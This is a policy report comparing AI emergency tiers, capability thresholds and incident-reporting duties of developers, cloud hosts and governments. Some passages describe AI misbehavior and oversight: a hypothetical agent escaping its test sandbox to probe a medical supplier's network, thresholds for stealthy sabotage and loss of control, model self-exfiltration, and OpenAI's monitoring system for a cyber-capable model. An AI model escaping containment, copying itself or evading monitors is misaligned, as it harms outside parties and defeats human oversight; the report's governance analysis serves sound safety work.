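# Harmonizing AI emergency tiers across developers, cloud providers and governments

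## What an AI emergency tier is and where tiers diverge

An AI emergency tier is one step on an ordered scale that an organization uses to grade the danger from an AI model, or from something a model has done, and to decide in advance how it will respond. Three kinds of organization keep such scales. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud providers, or hosts, rent out the computers on which those models train and run. Governments often use their scales to decide who must report what, and how fast. Each organization wrote its scale for its own purposes, so the same declared level can lead to a shutdown at one and an email at another. Harmonizing the tiers means changing the scales, or the links between them, so that when one organization declares a level, the others respond suitably.

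Several proposals for a shared scale circulated in 2026, and none appears to have taken effect by early December. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and reporting rules that regulators and independent groups use and finds that the field still lacks a standard classification for AI incidents. That makes it hard to compare how firms sort serious events from trivial ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for federal oversight of advanced models, lists the same gap as its first problem. It contrasts nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories with required safeguards for each, with AI developers, which write their own.

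### Trigger, label and measures

A tier has three parts. The trigger is the observed condition that puts a model or an event in the tier. The label is the tier's name or number, and the measures are the restrictions or duties that follow.

In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that connects triggers, labels and measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes one trigger as a model making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Such a model has crossed what the framework labels a "red line", and the measures can include restrictions on its further development or public release. An earlier "yellow line" calls for stronger protection and more oversight before work continues.

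Two scales can differ in their labels, triggers or measures while agreeing on the rest. If only the labels differ, people who know both scales lose a little time, and people who know one may misread the other. Different triggers are worse, because the organizations agree on what to do but disagree about whether it is time to do it. Legal definitions already differ in this way. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's law counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as reportable before anyone is hurt, whereas the European Union's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has occurred. Differences in measures are the easiest to miss, since organizations can agree on the level and the facts and still take incompatible actions.

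### Three things that people call a "level"

A capability level grades what a model could do, whether or not anything has happened. The red and yellow lines above are capability levels. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a judgment of the same kind from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic found the cyber potential of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow its release.

An incident severity level grades how bad an event is or could become. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, defines four such levels in its guidelines for generative AI services. An alert state is a declared degree of readiness that determines which measures organizations should take now. The best-known example is DEFCON, the US armed forces' readiness scale.

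Zhang and colleagues compare emergency preparedness to fire-resistant building codes rather than to fire escapes, which limit losses once a building is burning. If we extend their comparison, capability levels resemble the building codes, severity levels resemble the fire service's report on the blaze, and an alert state resembles the alarm bell.

Confusing one kind of tier with another leads to predictable errors. A ministry that mistakes a high capability level for a severity level will look for a breach to contain and, finding none, may conclude that the developer raised a false alarm. The opposite error is to take a low severity level to mean that no action is needed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes an example among the ten incidents it puts through its own eight-criterion procedure for deciding whether to escalate, alert or discard.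 Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but a hostile intruder could have pushed it to 4 or 5.

The procedure still returned "alert" because it includes a separate check for whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems. Judged by severity alone, the case would have looked minor. The exercise covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. It therefore illustrates the gap between severity and readiness but doesn't measure how often that gap matters.

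The three kinds of scale also behave differently over time. A model that can help write an attack today can still do so next month, so its capability level tends to stay the same, even if safeguards change who can use the capability. A severity level changes as investigators learn more and then settles. An alert state has to be lowered eventually or it loses its effect. Gomez and colleagues note a similar problem with harms that never stop, such as psychological harm to some chatbot users. If these harms trigger escalation permanently, escalation becomes meaningless, but if they never trigger it, the problem stays hidden. They suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm.

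### What each party can do

A developer can pause a training run, hold back a release, withdraw a model from its own service, or restrict what the model will do and for whom. It cannot recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, once an outsider has a copy. Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of incident, almost only developers can see the signs that precede harm, and they have the least institutional incentive to report them.

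A host can stop machines, cut network traffic or suspend a customer's account while knowing very little about the model involved. Suspending an account also stops the harmless work on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both hosts and developers, since they rent out computers and also train models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, divides the roles further, into developers, "inference providers" that host and run models, deployers that offer them to the public, and users. It recommends that governments require each group to secure the systems it controls.

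Governments can order, inspect or warn, but in the United States much of the power to give orders to frontier developers is still only proposed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September as voluntary, with internal and external safety audits among its main commitments. In November 2026, officials in California and members of Congress proposed powers to shut down dangerous models, but none of these proposals was law by November 23, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk officers. Warnings require less authority, and The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reports that in October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United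 States and China notify each other if something goes wrong with AI.

### One event, three Level 3s

A hypothetical case shows how these differences combine. Suppose a developer rents machines from a cloud provider to test an AI agent, a model that can take actions on its own. The agent escapes its test environment and starts probing a medical supplier's network. The developer, the cloud provider and the state agency responsible for AI incidents each have a Level 3, and this event triggers all three.

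| Who | Trigger for Level 3 | What Level 3 brings |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An agent acts outside its test environment | Tighter monitoring: staff review the agent's logs every hour while the test goes on |
| Host | A customer's machines attack an outside network | Suspension of the customer's account |
| State agency | A company reports unauthorized access to an outside system | Notification only: the agency informs other agencies |

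The developer's night team calls the host to say that the developer has gone to Level 3, by which it means close monitoring. The host's engineer looks up Level 3 in the host's own manual and suspends the account. This stops the agent, which may well be the right result, but it also stops the machines that were recording the agent's activity, so the developer can no longer find out whether the agent had copied itself or any stolen passwords elsewhere. Meanwhile, the state agency passes the report on. Officials in other agencies read "Level 3" and assume that somebody has ordered the developer to contain the agent, but nobody has, because the state agency's Level 3 doesn't include the power to give that order.

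The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a channel for receiving reports does not give anyone the capacity to act on them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest US developers.

### Numbers that run in opposite directions

The invented parties all numbered their tiers in the same direction, but real scales can run in opposite directions. DEFCON 5 is ordinary readiness and DEFCON 1 is the most severe state, while on the international scale for nuclear events level 1 is an anomaly and level 7 is a major accident.

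AI severity scales are also numbered in both directions. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from a US military safety standard. L1 is catastrophic and requires staff to halt automated processing immediately, while L4 is negligible and staff can defer it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, uses a five-level scale on which 5 is catastrophic, meaning more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. Level 4 is therefore the least severe level on the first scale and the second most severe on the other.

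Using words instead of numbers helps only partly. "Critical" is the second-worst grade on the four-level scale just described, but the worst on a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum for jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards). Numbers that rise with severity have one practical advantage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues summarize it, asks developers to define at least one tier for capabilities that current models have not reached. Adding a new top tier means renumbering the others if the most severe tier is 1, but not if the numbers rise with severity.

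### Harmonizing labels, triggers or measures

Agreeing on labels is the easiest kind of harmonization and the one most easily mistaken for full harmonization. The Forum's jailbreak scale, intended as a standard across companies, shows the limits of shared labels. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors grade each technique from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. The combined rating runs from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

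The added-capability component compares the jailbreak with what attackers can already get from existing models and tools, so the baseline moves as those improve. Attacks scored zero in 2026 and in 2028 may therefore be quite different. A moving baseline is sensible for engineers deciding which flaw to fix first, but it would be awkward in an agreement that attached fixed restrictions to each grade.

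Triggers are harder to align because they depend on things the parties must already share. Gomez and colleagues describe three layers: data about what is happening, definitions of what counts as an incident and how to score harm, and thresholds. If one layer has a gap, the layers above it don't work. For example, they note that OpenAI has published the share of ChatGPT users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured what it calls "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude. These measures overlap but differ, so nobody can add them up or set one threshold for both, and each developer ends up choosing its own baseline.

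Sidhu and colleagues note that the signals of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model, and that no single actor sees them all. A host cannot use a trigger based on a developer's internal test scores if it never receives those scores.

Identical measures would make little sense because the parties have different powers. A state agency can't review an agent's logs every hour, and a developer can't suspend a stranger's cloud account. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several ways of categorizing incidents can coexist because each is used to answer a different question, while conflicting definitions cause friction because a definition determines what people must do. By the same reasoning, a host may suspend an account at the point where a state only notifies. This need not cause harm if each knows what the other will do. In the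 invented case, the damage occurred because the developer and the officials guessed wrong about someone else's measures.

### The powers to define, to declare and to compel

The power to define the tiers of a scale is separate from the power to declare that a model or event has reached one, and from any power to compel others to take the corresponding measures. Arguments over who should be "in charge" of AI emergencies often treat these three powers as one.

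Developers now mostly define their own scales and declare their own tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading who may use which AI capabilities, describes three options. Developers can assign tiers themselves, which is fast but lacks outside verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. An independent body can certify the assignments. The proposal favors having an independent body define the tiers, modeled on the IETF, which publishes the Internet's technical standards. Writing a standard does not by itself give a body the power to enforce it. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories instead asked Congress to give government, not companies, the power to set binding standards.

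The November shutdown proposals have the reverse problem: they include a power to compel but barely define when it applies. Bureau of AI observes that the available summaries refer to an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger" without specifying what evidence would qualify, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure. State governors may already be in that position. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property, and that many let a governor who declares one suspend regulations and commandeer private property. Under such laws, declaring an emergency is nearly the same act as compelling a response. The Cato commentary argues that objective, verifiable findings should come first and that a lab's internal warning should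 not be enough without independent scrutiny.

That demand is in tension with Gomez and colleagues' finding that rules requiring confirmed harm miss cases where a developer recognizes a danger but cannot observe the damage. They would escalate immediately if a model helped someone toward a biological or chemical weapon, if its weights leaked, or if its developer lost control of it. The two positions conflict only if a declaration automatically triggers coercion. A scale could put every party on alert within an hour of a developer's unverified warning and still require independent evidence before anyone seizes a data center.

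## The scales that developers and cloud providers have written

Anthropic released the first developer's scale in September 2023. METR, a research group, had introduced the idea earlier that year. Eleven other companies have since published policies of the same general kind, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers all twelve. Nine contain capability levels that call for new safeguards. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI are among the companies that say when they would stop a release but not when they would stop development.

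METR's comparison dates from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The other companies' thresholds below come from that comparison, except where a company has published something newer.

### What puts a model over a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind.

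Anthropic calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models, though neither label appears in the policy. In one of these reports, Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Another threshold concerns models with wide access to sensitive systems and enough autonomy and stealth to carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The last concerns models that automate research, above all AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

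The pace of progress "doubles" here if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean 81-fold growth in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". An outside body would find it harder still, since it would have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

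OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical one opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a second scale, with Tiers 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control. Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN weapons repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly.

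The two scales differ on loss of control, however. The governance framework gives it three tiers, while the main safety framework listed autonomous replication and the bypassing of safeguards only as "Research Categories". OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for these categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It has separate sets of these levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). The term covers every threshold on DeepMind's scale, including the lowest, and is easy to confuse with OpenAI's "Critical", which refers only to the top step of OpenAI's scale.

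Microsoft grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, using qualitative descriptions. Meta grades models as moderate, high or critical according to how far they would uniquely enable one of its written threat scenarios. Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI relies more than most companies on numerical benchmark results.

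### One biological capability on four scales

Biology is the best area for a direct comparison because nearly every company with capability thresholds includes it. The table lists the levels that METR quotes for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft beside Anthropic's current ones.

| Level | Who gains the ability | To do what | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters dangerous requests, controls exemptions, protects the model's weights |
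| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a top specialist | Develop new weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Extends at least the same protections to more uses; advises policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Puts safeguards in place before release and security controls during development |
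| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a regulated or new one | Requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release |
| DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Applies security and deployment mitigations |
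| Microsoft, high | A medium-skilled person, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a new one | Decides on mitigations and deployment |
| Microsoft, critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or develop a highly dangerous new one | Decides on mitigations and deployment |

High and CB-1 look like the same step, and for many models they would be. OpenAI would rate a model High if it could guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen. Anthropic would rate the same model CB-1, provided the resulting weapon could do catastrophic damage. Microsoft would rate it high if the student counts as medium-skilled and critical if not. DeepMind's evaluators would have to work through reference scenarios and estimate how much extra harm to expect.

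The scales differ more for a model that controls laboratory equipment and produces a known, regulated pathogen without human help. That capability meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, so the company would need safeguards even while the model was still in development. It does not by itself meet CB-2, because the weapon isn't new, so Anthropic could leave the model at CB-1, with the protections it already applies to its released models. A host that treated Critical and CB-2 as equivalent, because each is the higher of two levels, would misclassify this model.

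The companies also measure models against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI altogether. These baselines stay fixed as models improve, unlike the one in the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale, but a model can exceed one company's baseline more easily than another's.

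Even with identical definitions, companies could disagree about how much proof they need before declaring a level. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. It explains in its governance framework that its routine tests can help show that a model has not reached a level, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Anthropic likewise "treats" some models as CB-1, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

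CB-2 is harder to test for. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that its strongest publicly known model at the time fell short of CB-2. The reviewers point out that this conclusion depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat, which matters if a government or a host wants a quick second opinion. The newest automated test they knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026, one model generation earlier.

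### Cyber: Critical at OpenAI, no threshold at Anthropic

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Its earlier models had reached only High, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains the assessment.

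The restrictions began well before September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes those that the suspected level had already triggered. Work on Astra had to meet the company's strictest security requirements, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until staff had moved them to better-protected machines. OpenAI also extended its monitoring requirement to all tool use by Astra, and to trial-and-error training and tool-based tests of other models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

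The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each piece of text it produces, then pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the company's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

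This pager alert is closer to an alert state than "Critical" is, because an event triggers it and staff have a default action to take. But OpenAI doesn't mention anyone outside the company on the pager list. If the model were running on rented machines, the cloud provider could learn about the alert only if someone decided to tell it.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no cyber entry, though the version that METR compared in 2025 covered cyber operations as a threat. Under the current policy, a model with Astra's hacking ability would not cross any threshold because of that ability alone, although it might cross the one for sabotage or the one for automated research. Anthropic still slowed the release of Mythos 5 over its cyber potential, as Hersman described, but it declared no tier that an outsider could have seen. A translation table that lists only tiers would miss serious restrictions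 that companies impose without one.

### The pause that became conditional

Until 2026, Anthropic linked its thresholds to a public commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

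Anthropic dropped that promise when version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, and that if one careful company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

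Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". First, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, with no competitor close to building such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all the competitors with such models can make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

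The term "highly capable" is the detail most likely to mislead an outsider. Anthropic defines it by the automated-research threshold, so reaching CB-2 would not by itself activate either commitment. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that an April revision made its freedom to do so clearer. However, a host cannot plan around a pause in those cases as it could if Anthropic had promised one.

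Some people overestimated Anthropic's old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a writer who speaks of Anthropic as "we", points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's new version makes more depend on competitors from the start. The same threshold can now bring a delay one month and none the next because a rival has caught up. A cloud provider using a table to translate between developers' levels would therefore need to know where competitors stand as well as the level.

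The vocabulary changed along with the commitments. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", such as ASL-3, referred to both models and their safeguards until October 2024, and have referred only to safeguards since then. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used them for its current protections, without specifying future ones. ASL-3 is therefore a set of measures, and CB-1 is a capability level that calls for them.

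Developers also change their definitions, so a table written in January 2026 to translate between their scales would have been wrong by March. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, changing its definition of automated research in two of the later ones and its threshold for new weapons in another. Its older weapons thresholds had also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework too.

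### Who decides, and who hears about it

In-house experts at Anthropic draft a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

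An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The trust can also request one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. That timetable is sensible for examining a difficult judgment but far too slow for an emergency. The reports can't substitute for an alert, and Anthropic doesn't claim they can.

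OpenAI's arrangement is similar in its early steps. According to the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, but does not make the final decision. OpenAI grades models' capabilities under this framework and handles incidents under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know, and then check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The public documents don't give the severity grades for incidents, so an outside agency cannot tell in advance which grade would lead OpenAI to call it.

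For the other developers, METR finds some provision for oversight in all twelve policies. It also finds that companies differ in whether they would stop work, and an outsider can't tell from a tier's definition alone who has the authority to stop it.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft as hosts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear in METR's comparison because they develop models. Their policies do not automatically cover models that customers run on their machines. In the passage METR quotes, Amazon's trigger is a test showing that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold, after which the development team applies safeguards. A customer's model doesn't meet that condition, however dangerous it is. Microsoft's policy and OpenAI's are both titled *Frontier Governance Framework*, which could add to confusion in calls between the two companies, which work together.

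Cloud providers grade severity mostly for technical support. The grade depends on how badly a fault disrupts the customer's business, and it determines how quickly an engineer should reply. A retailer whose checkout has stopped working gets a high grade even though nobody is in danger. If an AI agent attacks a hospital from a rented machine that is working normally, the agent's operator has no reason to open a support case.

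Cloud providers handle danger to outsiders through their contracts, which commonly allow them to suspend a customer whose activity threatens the service or other people. Suspension is quick because the provider needs to know little about the model. However, a right to suspend does not provide for the intermediate responses that an AI emergency might need, such as cutting a machine's internet access while preserving its logs.

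Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any cloud provider has written an AI emergency tier for its customers' models. The general threshold definitions that METR quotes from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contain none, but METR set out to compare developers, and a provider could have such a tier in an internal manual. That would help the provider's own staff but do little for a developer that needed to know what would happen to its machines.

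The double role creates a conflict of interest as well as a gap. A host that sells its own models competes with some of its customers. A developer may hesitate to tell the host about a serious weakness, and may see a suspension that the host considers prudent as an attack on a rival. The host also has a reason to hesitate before suspending a customer, who may be paying it a lot of money. These are incentives rather than documented behavior, but an agreement on shared tiers would have to address them, for example by letting the host's security staff receive warnings that its model-building staff cannot see.

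Responding to an emergency is more complicated when a developer sells one model through several clouds. If the developer discovers a jailbreak dangerous enough to move the model up a tier, it can immediately tighten the filters on its own service. But if two hosts run their own copies, each must install the change, and an attacker can use whichever host is slower. If one host withdraws the model and the other keeps selling it, customers can switch, so the careful host loses business while the risk to the public stays much the same. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses applies here on a smaller scale.

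Developers and cloud providers could agree in advance, in their sale contracts, to apply the same restrictions at the same time. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy. The officer could use this review to insist on such an agreement, but the policy does not require it. Nor does the policy require Anthropic to tell partners about a new level at the same time as its board.

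### What experts would accept in a common scale

In 2025, two groups of researchers published work on what a more standard approach might look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo has fifteen authors but doesn't list the participants or give their number, and its conclusions come from discussion rather than votes. Its central idea is to grade AI systems by their expected harm and fix the response to each grade in advance.

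This differs from what most developers do. A capability test measures what a model can do, but expected harm also depends on how likely someone is to misuse it, how well the safeguards work and how bad the result would be. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one are not. A model can therefore move up a tier without any change to its weights if someone finds a new jailbreak or a skilled hostile group appears. To set tiers this way, developers would need information that governments are better placed to collect.

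The participants favored numbers where reliable estimates are possible. This may be true of cybersecurity, since existing reporting systems record many attacks, and minor harms are likely to come before major ones. Where the error bars would be too wide, as with loss of control, they preferred written scenarios, with capability levels as a last resort. They also wanted safety margins, so that an uncertain measurement would not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. OpenAI's practice of acting when it cannot rule out that a system has reached a given level provides a crude margin of this kind.

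The memo doesn't settle how closely a tier should determine the measures. One option is a risk budget, under which a company chooses any combination of safeguards that brings the danger down to an acceptable tier. This encourages companies to find cheaper and better safeguards. The alternative is for a regulator to require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever the cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is young and regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against danger. Required safeguards would also suit hosts and governments during an emergency, because they could tell from the tier what the developer had to do, without having to ask.

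Participants at the meeting agreed that the current division of work between companies, governments and outside experts is probably not the best one, but they did not agree on a replacement. The paper argues that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, but warns that companies could come to dominate the officials and auditors who oversee them.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, 43.8% of the 379 invited in autumn 2024. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI policy group and Oxford, invited 268 people from the OECD group's own network of experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Forty-five people, at least three of whom had also taken the survey, answered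 open questions in a public consultation.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaving the job to companies now and governments later (−1.03). They also opposed having governments set thresholds alone, but much more mildly (−0.42). These answers support shared ownership of any common scale, but the questions were about thresholds in general, not emergency declarations.

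Respondents agreed less on the details that a common scale would need. Almost a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, so there was less enthusiasm for the idea than the Oxford memo might suggest. A quarter were neutral on whether there should be more than two tiers of risk. The statement that capability thresholds should decide whether development pauses was among the most divisive in the survey. Only one participant in the public consultation called for global harmonization, but that may be because none of the six open questions asked about it directly.

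Schuett and colleagues warn that their survey may have made thresholds look desirable because they never asked participants whether thresholds were the right tool, though some participants doubted that they were. The answers also predate Astra and Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise, so they reflect what experts thought before developers had much experience with the upper ends of their scales.

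Participants from outside the private sector strongly supported requiring a company that exceeds a capability threshold to notify an independent public body, with an average score of 1.33. Private-sector participants, the group closest to the companies that would have to give notice, supported it less, with an average of 0.5. They made up about a fifth of those who gave their sector, so their average is a rough estimate.

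## The scales and reporting duties that governments have written

Several governments have laws that require companies to report certain incidents to a public body. Most of these laws have no numbered levels. Each defines the events it covers, sets deadlines for reporting them and leaves the company to judge whether an event qualifies. Different deadlines can still rank events, as when a law allows two days to report one kind and fifteen to report another. China and the United States also have numbered scales for cyber incidents, which predate AI agents but may have to cover incidents involving them.

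### Europe: two days, five, ten or fifteen

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two articles of the EU AI Act require providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers have up to 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law on a wide scale. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the act says have "systemic risk". Their providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the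 European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

If a hiring tool built on such a model goes badly wrong, the toolmaker and the model's developer could therefore have to report the same event under different articles, to different offices. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers Article 73 but not Article 55. In it, the Commission also states that it aims to align incident monitoring, wherever possible, with a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

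For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Each deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, not from when the event happens.

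The first report covers what happened, who suffered, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident is resolved when the company has taken corrective measures, so a slow company could keep one open for a long time as long as it kept sending updates.

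These deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity, since a stolen model can go on doing damage while officials wait for a report. A report is due in five days for a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, and in ten for a death. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the deadlines as depending on the severity of the incident. That is a fair summary of the intention, but an official who read the deadlines as severity levels would rank a death below a theft.

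The code is unclear about whether companies must report a model's escape if it does no harm. It lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", in which a model or an intruder takes the weights out of secure storage, among the cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days. But its glossary gives priority to the act's definitions, and the act's list of serious incidents doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. On a strict reading, a model that copies itself elsewhere and harms nobody has caused only a "near miss", the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Companies need not report a near miss on its own, though they include patterns of near misses when they report a related serious incident.

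It seems more natural to read the code as counting self-exfiltration even when it causes no death or serious damage, because naming it would otherwise add little. A careful company would report within five days and let the AI Office decide whether the incident counts.

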